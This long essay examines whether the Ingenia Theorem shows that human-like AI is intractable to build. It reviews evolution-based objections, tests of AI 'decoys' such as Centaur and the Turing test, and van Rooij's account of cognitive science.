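They proved that this problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of mind, by reduction from a puzzle about dividing people into groups of three. Given a list of permitted groups, the puzzle is to decide whether one can choose some of them so that everyone is in exactly one.

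A simple mind that relies on a rule of thumb can be hard to find. Suppose a creature can perceive 100 features of a situation but only has time to use 20. Using them is quick, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20. A classical mind is easier to find because one short program, which tries every action and picks the best, works in any environment, but that program takes too long to run.

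| Kind of mind | Running it | Evolving it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-rational, toolbox or modular | tractable | NP-hard |
| Classically rational | NP-hard | tractable |

Rich and colleagues treat evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and argue that randomised search is subject to the same limits. This is their reply to the possible objection that evolution is random and has no goal. Like the Ingenia Theorem, it assumes that NP is not contained in BPP.

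Like the theorem, Rich and colleagues' result concerns the worst case. It rules out a process that would produce a suitable mind for every possible set of situations and scores, but evolution only had to produce minds suited to environments on Earth. They suspect that evolution only partly configured minds, which configure the rest themselves, and that the world must be "friendly", in that the problems that arise in it tend to be ones that minds, and perhaps evolution, can solve. They admit that this isn't yet an explanation.

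Children evidently learn human-like behaviour, so it is sensible to ask how they do it when a worst-case result says that learning it is intractable. Their success suggests that the task is tractable for at least some learners, which undercuts the 2024 paper's conclusion about AI.

Evolution also fits AI-by-Learning poorly, because it had no samples of human behaviour to copy. It kept whatever survived, and humans were one of the results. Researchers disagree about whether evolution resembles AI training. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it doesn't, because evolution searches over ways of learning. Each creature learns from scratch, over billions of steps, before evolution takes one step, and then the creature is gone. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training a language model is more like a greatly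 accelerated evolution than like a child's learning. If they are right, comparing Llama's 15 trillion tokens with a child's 66 million words is unfair, because Llama's training also has to supply what the child inherits.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy turns the objection from evolution into a dilemma. The Earth is a physical system that produced organisms that use language at a human level. If producing such organisms is computationally intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

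Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an unlikely event, and he calls that doubt only somewhat uncommon. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents expected P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy concludes that sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may be assuming what they set out to prove.

The Ingenia Theorem doesn't provide the premise he needs, because it concerns learning from samples, not producing organisms. The 2024 paper's abstract comes closer with its broad claim that "creating" systems with human-like cognition is intractable. If "creating" includes evolution, the dilemma is a fair challenge to that claim.

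But someone who thinks the task is NP-hard has a third option, which is that the case on Earth was easy. NP-hard problems have many easy cases, and evolution had to solve only one. It can't have done so by trying genomes at random. Suppose that 10³⁰ microbes, roughly the number alive today, had each divided once an hour for four billion years. That would make fewer than 2¹⁴⁵ cells, enough to find a particular sequence of about 72 base pairs by luck, but the human genome has three billion. Evolution must have been able to build on partial successes, such as eyes that see only a little. If a path of small improvements led to human brains, evolution could have produced them without a miracle and without P = NP.

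P = NP wouldn't explain much by itself either, because it wouldn't mean that mutation and selection are a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems.

Guerzhoy also mentions a way to make the unlikely event easier to accept. Observers can only find themselves on planets where observers evolved. Suppose the chance of human-level language evolving is 10⁻³⁰ per planet and the universe has 10⁴⁰ planets. About ten billion planets would then have speakers. The observable universe contains far fewer planets than that calculation assumes, but cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the whole universe is vastly larger, or infinite. Guerzhoy's choice is therefore less clear than he suggests, because someone could believe that P ≠ NP, that human-level language is astronomically unlikely to evolve on any given planet, and that it was bound to evolve somewhere.

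Luck could explain how evolution produced human behaviour, since we would not be here to observe a failure, but it can't explain how children learn that behaviour. More than 100 million babies are born every year, and nearly all who survive and grow up among people learn to behave like them. If each success were astronomically unlikely, each of us should expect to see almost none besides our own. So even if evolution was lucky, learning human behaviour with a human brain must be feasible.

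### Are machines exempt too?

The theorem doesn't apply to children because no child has to succeed on every samplable distribution. A child who grew up among the encrypting clerks would learn to talk but never to predict the cipher. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to a machine that only has to behave like a human. To apply it to machines but not to children, van Rooij and colleagues would need to point to some other difference between them.

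The most obvious difference is that children inherit a learning method, while engineers have to build one. Building one may be very hard, and the existence of humans is no evidence that engineers can do it within a few decades, since evolution took about four billion years. But the theorem doesn't measure this difficulty, because it assumes that Ingenia, its hypothetical engineer, already has the learning method.

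## How does the theorem fit with AI systems that already behave like people?

Machine learning has already produced chatbots that many people find human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection and call the chatbots decoys. They argue that because AI-by-Learning is intractable, every existing system must make many errors, which "cannot be contained to be small". In their view, people overlook the errors because most tests are too easy and because AI researchers tend to describe any improvement on earlier systems as good performance. They say a rigorous test would quickly show that the systems behave "qualitatively differently from humans".

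They apply this to single capacities, such as language and perception, as well as to whole minds. They also think it explains a cycle in which someone announces that AI has acquired a human ability and someone else debunks the claim. One of their examples is the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger models, which can result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right 90% of the time, so that the whole answer is right only about 35% of the time. If the rate per digit rises to 99%, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time, and a small improvement looks like a sudden one. The ability didn't appear suddenly in this case, but the better model really can add.

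In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the argument and add that decoys "are not hard to unmask" with careful tests or even common sense. In Radboud University's press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij makes the broader claim that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

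The theorem can't establish any of this alone, because it doesn't show that efficient learners fail to learn human behaviour. The decoy account therefore depends on the tests.

### Distorted speech and simple sentences

Van Rooij and colleagues cite two studies as examples of rigorous testing. Their co-author Adolfi led the first, *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022). The researchers distorted recordings of speech in eight ways and compared how well neural networks recognised the words with how well people had done in earlier experiments.

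For five of the distortions, the networks followed the human pattern, although nobody had trained them on distorted speech. For example, if an experimenter cuts a recording into short pieces and plays each piece backwards, people understand it perfectly when the pieces last between 5 and 50 milliseconds, and still understand some of it above 100 milliseconds. The networks' results were very similar. When noise or silence interrupted the speech, the networks differed from each other, and one came fairly close to people.

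All the networks failed on the eighth distortion. People struggle with speech at nearly three times its normal speed, but they understand far more of it if the experimenter cuts it up and inserts silences that restore roughly the original length. The networks did worse with the silences.

This is a difference in kind, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed it. But Adolfi and colleagues suspect that the networks lack a mechanism, such as the brain rhythms that may help people divide speech into chunks, and suggest building one in. If they are right, a better design could close the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no efficient method can. Chopped-up fast speech is also rare outside a laboratory, so failing on it would hardly affect a program's score on the human distribution.

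In the other study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts. One text says that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. For the final version of the study, they tested seven language models between December 2023 and February 2024. Each model answered every question six times, three times with no length limit and three times in one word. For comparison, 400 people each answered half of the questions three times.

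As a group, the models did no better than chance, while the people were mostly right and rarely changed their answers. Some of the models' mistakes were also strange. For example, given that John read to himself, to Anthony and to Franck, Google's Gemini couldn't determine whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because it had no information about what John was reading.

However, scores varied widely around the group average. Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, did worse than chance, two models scored 66%, and GPT-4 scored 83%. Half of the questions had the answer "yes", so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. On these questions, GPT-4 performs well above the theorem's low threshold, which the 2024 paper says existing systems fail to meet.

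Dentella and colleagues also compare GPT-4 with the best people instead of the average person. They note that 51 people answered every question correctly and GPT-4 did not, but the other 349 people didn't either.

### What happened when others repeated the language test

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 120 new people. Those who saw the text and the question together got 85% right, compared with about 90% in the original study. Those who saw the question only after the text had disappeared got 73%. Two newer OpenAI models, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat both groups.

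GPT-4's original answers also beat those of the group that couldn't reread the text. Rakshit and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison, because people normally reread only when they have failed to understand. That is debatable, since a model always has the whole text available. The newer models' results don't depend on which group is used for comparison, though these models may have been trained on the published questions.

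The retest also showed that people and the weaker models struggled with the same questions. These used verbs such as "kiss" and "hug", which suggest that the other person did the same in return. If Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed? The answer in the key was no, but many people assume that Alice kissed her back.

The original marking had problems too. Rakshit and colleagues asked about 350 people to judge the models' 840 longer answers, and changed a mark only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 marks from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong.

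Dentella and colleagues introduced their study with some grammar judgements that models got wrong. Rakshit and colleagues found that ordinary people disagree with the textbook answer on six of seven such sentences. Seven sentences are too few to show much about how well models judge grammar in general, but the finding weakens the claim that the errors are distinctly non-human.

Van Rooij and Guest cite the original study in their 2026 article but not the retest, which came out in March 2026, perhaps too late for them to include. The retest removes most of the support the original gave them, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is human-like. A close imitation of people would score about 85% on these questions and make the same mistakes about kissing that people do, so a model that scores much higher is less like them in that respect.

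### Predicting people's choices

A better test of likeness is whether a model can predict what people do, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to do this, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. The extra training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

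Binz and colleagues held back the data of a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices these people made. The average probability per choice (a geometric mean) was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for specialised models from psychology, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Guessing evenly gives 50% when there are two options and less when there are more. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

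Centaur also took part in three experiments with only its own earlier choices to guide it. In the slot-machine experiment, it scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored the unfamiliar machine about as much as they did. In another experiment, it reproduced the mix of strategies found in the population, not just the average. The theorem's criterion doesn't require this, since it ignores how often people behave in each way.

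The criterion doesn't fit this kind of data very well. If some people choose the left machine and others the right, both choices are human behaviours, so a program would be right whichever it chose. The 2024 model excludes such cases. But under any sensible version of "better than chance", Centaur meets the criterion for the situations in these experiments.

It is less clear how far this extends. Centaur still predicted choices well when a familiar experiment had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a slot-machine experiment had three machines instead of two. Binz and colleagues also tested it on logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a kind of reasoning they had left out of its training. It predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but it typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of only 19%. If these questions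 had the test's usual five options, giving each option the same probability would have meant 20%.

Other tests have found behaviour that is plainly not human. Jeffrey Bowers, who co-wrote the speech study, reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly concern learning and decision-making, come largely from Western, educated participants, and exclude experiments that can't be put into words. People can also behave differently outside the laboratory. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) describe an experiment in which people explored a three-dimensional model of a home. Those who came across objects while searching for something remembered the objects better than those told to memorise them. An AI model trained only on explicit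 memory tests might predict the opposite.

### Behaving like a person and working like one

Critics of Centaur mostly raise other objections. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it offers no mechanism for how people think. The critique adds that the same approach could model data unrelated to cognition or even to humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Binz and colleagues mainly compare outputs. It argues that by doing so they assume functionalism, here the view that a system can count as cognitive because of what it does, however it works inside.

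Guest makes a similar point in Radboud University's press release. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone understood what caused them, but the tables didn't explain the tides.

These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. But a good tide table still predicts the tides accurately. If Centaur is like a tide table, it approximates human behaviour, at least in the kinds of experiment it was trained on, whereas the 2024 paper denies that existing systems do so "even approximately".

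The word "decoy" can therefore describe two kinds of system. One seems human in casual use but behaves differently under careful testing, as the speech recognisers did with the inserted silences. The other behaves just as people do, but for different reasons. The theorem is only about behaviour, so evidence that a system works differently inside doesn't support it. But a system that predicted people's behaviour perfectly could still be a decoy for a psychologist who wanted to know how people think.

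### Five minutes of conversation

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested behaviour in conversation, using the test that Turing proposed. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that role. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

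A perfect imitation would score about 50%, because the judges would have to guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so the judges took it for the human more often than they chose the real person, which suggests they were relying on poor clues. Five minutes is also a short test, and trained judges might do better. Van Rooij and colleagues can accept the result, since they say AI systems are sometimes impressive enough to fool people into thinking the systems are sentient.

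But it counts against the paper's claim that existing systems fall short of the theorem's standard. A program that only just met that standard would usually be recognisable as a program within a few replies.

### Could any result count against the decoy account?

Van Rooij and colleagues tell anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". This is good advice, since Adolfi and colleagues found the failure with inserted silences by continuing to test networks that had done well on other distortions.

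No test could disprove the claim that every AI system is a decoy, because any difference from people makes the system a decoy, and a test that finds no difference is dismissed as not critical enough. A determined tester will always find some difference, even between two people. A Dutch speaker and a Japanese speaker respond differently to almost every sentence, but neither is a decoy.

Van Rooij and colleagues counted the language study as a rigorous test when the models did badly. Either it was rigorous and should also count when later models do well, or it was poor evidence in the first place.

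To make the account testable, researchers would have to choose the situations, the score and the pass mark in advance. They would also have to measure whether the system differs from people by more than people differ from each other. Carvalho and Lampinen recommend another useful condition, that the same model should predict behaviour in new and increasingly natural settings.

The 2024 paper suggests a testable prediction: the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" to situations of real-world complexity, because the resources needed grow too fast. Researchers could train models to predict what people will say after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words of conversation, and measure how much computation it takes to reach the same accuracy at each length. Slow growth in computation would count against the prediction. Very rapid growth would support the paper's pessimism about current methods, though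 the cause could be something other than intractability, such as a shortage of long conversations to learn from.

### Ability without imitation

So far the question has been whether AI systems resemble people, but the forecast that AGI is not coming soon is about what they can do. Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two by treating AGI as human-level AI, which can "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". That is an ability, whereas AI-by-Learning only requires behaviour that humans might show.

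Suppose a person is asked to multiply two 20-digit numbers within a second. They might laugh, guess or give up. In this situation, a program passes the theorem's test if it gives up but fails if it gives the right answer, because no human would do that.

A system can also become very capable without human examples. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no record of human games. It won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't apply to this kind of learning, because the program wasn't trained to match samples of behaviour.

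Go is a narrow task with fixed rules, but developers now use rewards to train general language models too. They first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people. Then they give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The reward is the same whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way, so the goal at this stage is no longer to imitate people.

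The results in mathematics go well beyond imitation. In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in late November the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. No sample of human behaviour could have contained these solutions, because everyone who had tried to find them had failed.

These results don't show that an AI system can do everything a person can. A computer can check a proof, but it can't easily check whether advice was wise or a joke was funny, so developers often use human judgements to train models for such tasks. Learning from rewards may also be intractable in general, but proving that would require a different theorem, because AI-by-Learning doesn't include such rewards.

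## Can minds be computable and yet out of reach of machine learning?

Van Rooij and colleagues hold that a computer could in principle reproduce a mind, since a mind may be a computation, but that nobody can achieve this in practice. They defend computationalism in the same paper in which they reject human-like AI because their main concern is helping psychologists understand how people think. An AI system could solve problems that no person can solve and still not help psychologists do this.

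"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." A winged pig is logically possible, but nobody has a way to get one.

The position is consistent, because something can exist even if there is no feasible way to find it. Suppose a safe opens with a 40-digit code. Anyone who has the code can open the safe in a minute, but a machine trying a billion codes a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to try them all. Similarly, a program that behaves like a human could exist and run fast even if no efficient method could find it.

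Minds may not be like this. A safe gives no hint when a guess is nearly right, whereas samples of human behaviour contain a lot of information about whatever produced them. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't show how hard that information is to use. It also covers only learning from samples, whereas van Rooij and colleagues conclude more broadly that remaking a mind is intractable, which would rule out even methods such as copying a brain cell by cell.

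### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues coined the word "makeism" for a set of beliefs that they think people wrongly infer from computationalism. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the definition from their 2023 preprint. Makeists believe that computationalism implies that

- (a) it is possible to make cognition on a computer
- (b) if we make it, we can explain or understand it
- (c) possibly, we have to make it in order to explain or understand it.

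People often support makeism with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." At most, this supports (c), that understanding requires making, but not (b), that making is enough for understanding. People baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. Even (c) is doubtful as a general rule, since astronomers understand eclipses without creating any.

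Van Rooij and colleagues trace makeism back to the early years of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". He expected that in the "visible future" they would handle every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described AI researchers' working hypothesis that human thinking consists entirely of information processes, that scientists can explain these processes, and that programmers can then make a computer carry out any of them. Van Rooij and colleagues object to the last step, from explaining a process to being able to build it.

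Wendy Lehnert applied this approach to language in 1977. She asked what experiment could possibly show how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?" She proposed instead writing a program that answers questions and seeing where it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues read her as accepting (a) and (b), though they admit they may be misreading her. Lehnert was particularly interested in the failures because they pointed to problems the theory had overlooked. A researcher could value these failures without believing that the program thinks or that a working program would be self-explanatory.

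Van Rooij and colleagues think the theorem makes it unsurprising that early enthusiasm for this project faded. But Simon and Lehnert wrote their programs by hand, based on ideas about how people solve problems or understand questions. AI-by-Learning starts from samples of behaviour, so its difficulty isn't a good explanation of what went wrong with their work.

The term *wishful mnemonics* links makeism to a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. If a programmer calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND", people may believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understands anything. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly worry that makeists easily mistake a model of the mind for a mind, because they believe the model could be one.

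### Theories that nobody has to build

In 1983 Simon said AI had two goals: to get computers to do smart things for people, and to simulate people to find out how they work. Van Rooij and colleagues want to revive the second goal without expecting the simulation to be a mind.

They start by describing a mental ability as a computational problem, stating precisely what goes in and what should come out. This is the first of David Marr's three levels of explanation, and it leaves open what procedure people use and how the brain carries it out. For example, brains, computers, water pipes and groups of people can all sort a list, and there are many procedures for doing it. If ten procedures fit what people do and each could run on five kinds of brain mechanism, there are 50 candidate theories, and we can't choose between them from behaviour alone.

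Tractability can rule out some theories before anyone runs an experiment. Suppose a psychologist proposes that listeners identify the jokes in a conversation by choosing the most probable interpretation of the whole conversation. A conversation of 30 remarks, each either serious or a joke, has about a billion interpretations. If any remark can affect the meaning of any other, finding the most probable interpretation is NP-hard in general. In their earlier paper on rational analysis, van Rooij and colleagues report that for many theories of this kind, several sorts of approximate answer are just as hard to find.

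The psychologist can amend the theory by assuming that each remark depends only on the one before. A listener then needs to remember only the best interpretation so far that ends with a serious remark and the best that ends with a joke. With each new remark, the listener extends both interpretations in two ways and keeps the better one for each ending. For 30 remarks, this takes about 120 small calculations instead of a billion.

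The amended theory also makes a new prediction, that listeners will struggle when a late remark changes the meaning of a much earlier one. If they don't, the psychologist has to look for a different restriction.

Some psychologists, including Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, have argued that such theories needn't be tractable, because people only behave as if they did the calculations, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that something in the listener still has to produce the right interpretation in time. If the problem is NP-hard, no process, conscious or not, can do this for every conversation. If listeners use a shortcut that sometimes gives a different answer, the original theory is wrong about those conversations. Birds fly well in normal weather but may fail in a violent storm, so a theory of flight only has to cover the conditions in which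 they manage to fly.

Van Rooij and colleagues also see a use for computer simulation as a kind of thought experiment. For example, a researcher can remove connections from a simulated network to see whether the damage produces a particular pattern of memory loss. If it does, the researcher has shown that such damage could cause the memory loss in patients, but not that it does.

### Could researchers build a mind piece by piece?

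Van Rooij and colleagues argue that modelling language, memory, perception and so on separately, then joining the models, would not get around the theorem, because if both steps were tractable, they would together contradict it.

Even if the theorem covered human cognition, it would show only that modelling the parts and joining them can't both be easy. The difficulty could lie entirely in the joining, as it does in 3-SAT, where a single clause with three variables is trivial to satisfy because seven of the eight ways to set the variables make it true, but finding one setting that makes every clause true at once is NP-hard.

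Van Rooij and colleagues have a separate reason to think that individual abilities are hard to model too. They regard abilities such as language and reasoning as domain-general, so they expect modelling any one of them to be about as hard as modelling the whole mind. This is also a claim about people, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

The argument also assumes that the researchers who build the parts have the same information as Dr. Ingenia. Their success would contradict the theorem only if their method would solve AI-by-Learning, where the learner gets only pairs of situations and behaviours. Psychologists can also record brain activity, study patients who have lost a single ability, and ask people to think aloud. If a piecemeal method needs such data, its success wouldn't contradict the theorem, even if the theorem applied to people. Extra information can make learning much easier,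 as in the parity task, where a network learned nothing from questions and answers alone but learned easily once the training data included the intermediate steps.

### How hard is it to explain a mind?

Three years before the Ingenia Theorem, *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) analysed the work of cognitive scientists in a similar way. Two of the four researchers, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, had long studied the complexity of theories of the mind. The paper's fictional scientist, Dr. Conjectura, has an error-free list of situations and the behaviours that some system showed in them. Conjectura must find an explanation that matches the whole list and is at most K characters long, since it has to fit into an article or a book. If none exists, Conjectura should report that.

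Conjectura may look for a function, which specifies what the system does in each situation, or for an algorithm, which also specifies how. The results are the same for both:

| Length of explanation | Solvable by some procedure | Solvable by a fast procedure | Quick to check a proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | no | no | no |
| At most K | yes | no | yes |

If explanations could be any length, a search might never end, so it couldn't establish that no explanation exists. A length limit lets Conjectura try them all in principle, but there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters in a 30-letter alphabet. The results hold even if every candidate explanation describes something that is quick to compute. They depend on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

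The guard puzzle is a small problem of this type, with the four labelled strings as the data and a rule with at most two requirements as the explanation.

Rich and colleagues present the implications as a dialogue in which a character called Conjectura raises objections. Conjectura objects that real explanations needn't fit all the data, but learns that fitting just half of the data is also intractable. Limiting the search to one favourite type of theory doesn't help either, unless that type is too simple to describe a mind. Conjectura could still find a good explanation by luck, and would then be able to recognise it.

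The main theorems are weaker than the dialogue suggests, because they establish that the task is intractable only for some of the languages in which a scientist might write explanations. An explanation counts as fitting the data if it allows the observed behaviour, even if it allows other behaviours too. If a language can express "anything may happen in any situation", that sentence fits any data. The hard cases therefore depend on which explanations the language and the scientist's background assumptions allow.

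The theorems also don't depend on the system being a mind. The situations could be dates and the behaviours the positions of Mars in the sky. Johannes Kepler found a short explanation for a list of such positions in the early 1600s, when he worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse. Psychologists don't need a method that works for every possible list any more than astronomers did.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest use these results and the Ingenia Theorem to argue that nobody can automate cognitive science. But if minds are computers, human scientists face the same limits. Van Rooij and Guest accept this, and say that scientists can only propose theories, often badly wrong ones, and carefully analyse how much those theories explain. A machine could in principle do that too. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is also NP-hard in general,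 yet AI models have found proofs that mathematicians had long looked for.

Rich and colleagues advise scientists not to reduce their thinking to a fixed procedure, and to tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches. They reason that no fixed number of fast procedures running in parallel can solve an intractable problem. But a real scientific community also has a limited number of members, so variety doesn't remove the difficulty. The advice may still be good, because researchers who all take the same approach will miss what other approaches could find.

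### Can a trained model help explain the mind?

Van Rooij and Guest's article closed a 2026 special issue on psychology and AI. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, another contributor, Judith Fan of Stanford University, recommends using generative AI to study how people create pictures, stories and music. Wulff and Mata (2025) propose a more modest use of language models, to help cognitive scientists clarify their concepts, formalise their theories and connect findings from different fields. Researchers can do this without assuming that the models resemble minds.

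Carvalho and Lampinen go further and argue that trained models should be part of the theories. In their view, a good theory combines a model that performs the same tasks as people, in realistic conditions, with a simpler account of why the model behaves as it does. They support this by citing van Rooij's own work on tractability, since an abstract theory may describe something that no system could compute for real problems. A working model at least shows that its method is feasible for the tasks it performs.

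One of their examples concerns the medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory. Researchers disagreed for years about whether people also need it to pick the odd one out from a set of pictures. Some found that patients with damage there did worse on "complex" pictures, but others found no such effect. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from earlier experiments through neural networks trained to recognise images. They found that people needed the medial temporal lobe when a network couldn't identify the odd picture, but not when it could. The earlier studies had called both kinds of pictures "complex", which explained much of the disagreement.

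Here a trained network helped resolve a dispute about the brain without anyone having to assume that the network was a mind. This is close to the kind of simulation that van Rooij and colleagues accept.

Van Rooij and Guest object to inferring too much from a match. Parts of a digital clock will correlate with parts of a mechanical one, for example, because both keep time, but the two work differently. Carvalho and Lampinen partly answer this objection by demanding a simpler account. They point to Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who worked out mathematically why simple neural networks learn broad distinctions before finer ones, as children do. The mathematics explains the networks, but further evidence is needed to show whether children follow the same order for the same reason.

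Carvalho and Lampinen also agree with the other side that researchers shouldn't base theories on black-box models trained to reproduce experimental data, such as Centaur, though they think these models may help with designing experiments.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum takes a position between them. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he treats language models as models of how people use language, and leaves most of the reasoning to probabilistic programs, which describe how a situation might develop and how likely each outcome is. In one study, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged which colour was more likely to fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into code for a simulation. Averaged over several runs, the simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model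 that worked from pictures.

For that study, researchers had written at least part of the program's knowledge of the world. In later work, Tenenbaum and colleagues had the system put together a small program for each new problem. Given the results of several canoe races, it estimated each athlete's strength. It could also take into account unexpected facts, such as an athlete having a stomach virus. Its estimates were closer to people's than those a language model made on its own.

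Tenenbaum argues that small, temporary models keep reasoning tractable, whereas one large model of the whole world would not. If he is right, people avoid the problem of joining all their knowledge by using only the few pieces they need. Choosing those pieces could still be hard, because almost anything a person knows might matter. In the prototype, the language model chooses them, and Tenenbaum describes the work as preliminary.

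### What depends on the theorem?

The case against treating AI systems as theories mostly holds without the Ingenia Theorem. Tide tables and clocks show that a good prediction isn't an explanation and that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Marr's levels don't depend on complexity theory. Using tractability to test theories requires both an assumption such as P ≠ NP and van Rooij's view that minds compute only what is feasible, but it doesn't require a proof about machine learning.

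Other parts of the programme need a version of the theorem that applies to people. Without one, van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that part (a) of makeism, the possibility of building a mind, is false in practice. The piecemeal argument and the claim that AI systems can't scale up to real-world complexity also lack their starting premise, although experiments could still support the claim about scaling.

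Building a complete human-like mind would not by itself explain how it thinks. Psychologists would still have to work that out, as they do with people, but they could stop the mind, copy it and change one part at a time. They could also train copies that never encounter a particular grammatical construction, an experiment that Carvalho and Lampinen describe as impossible with human learners.
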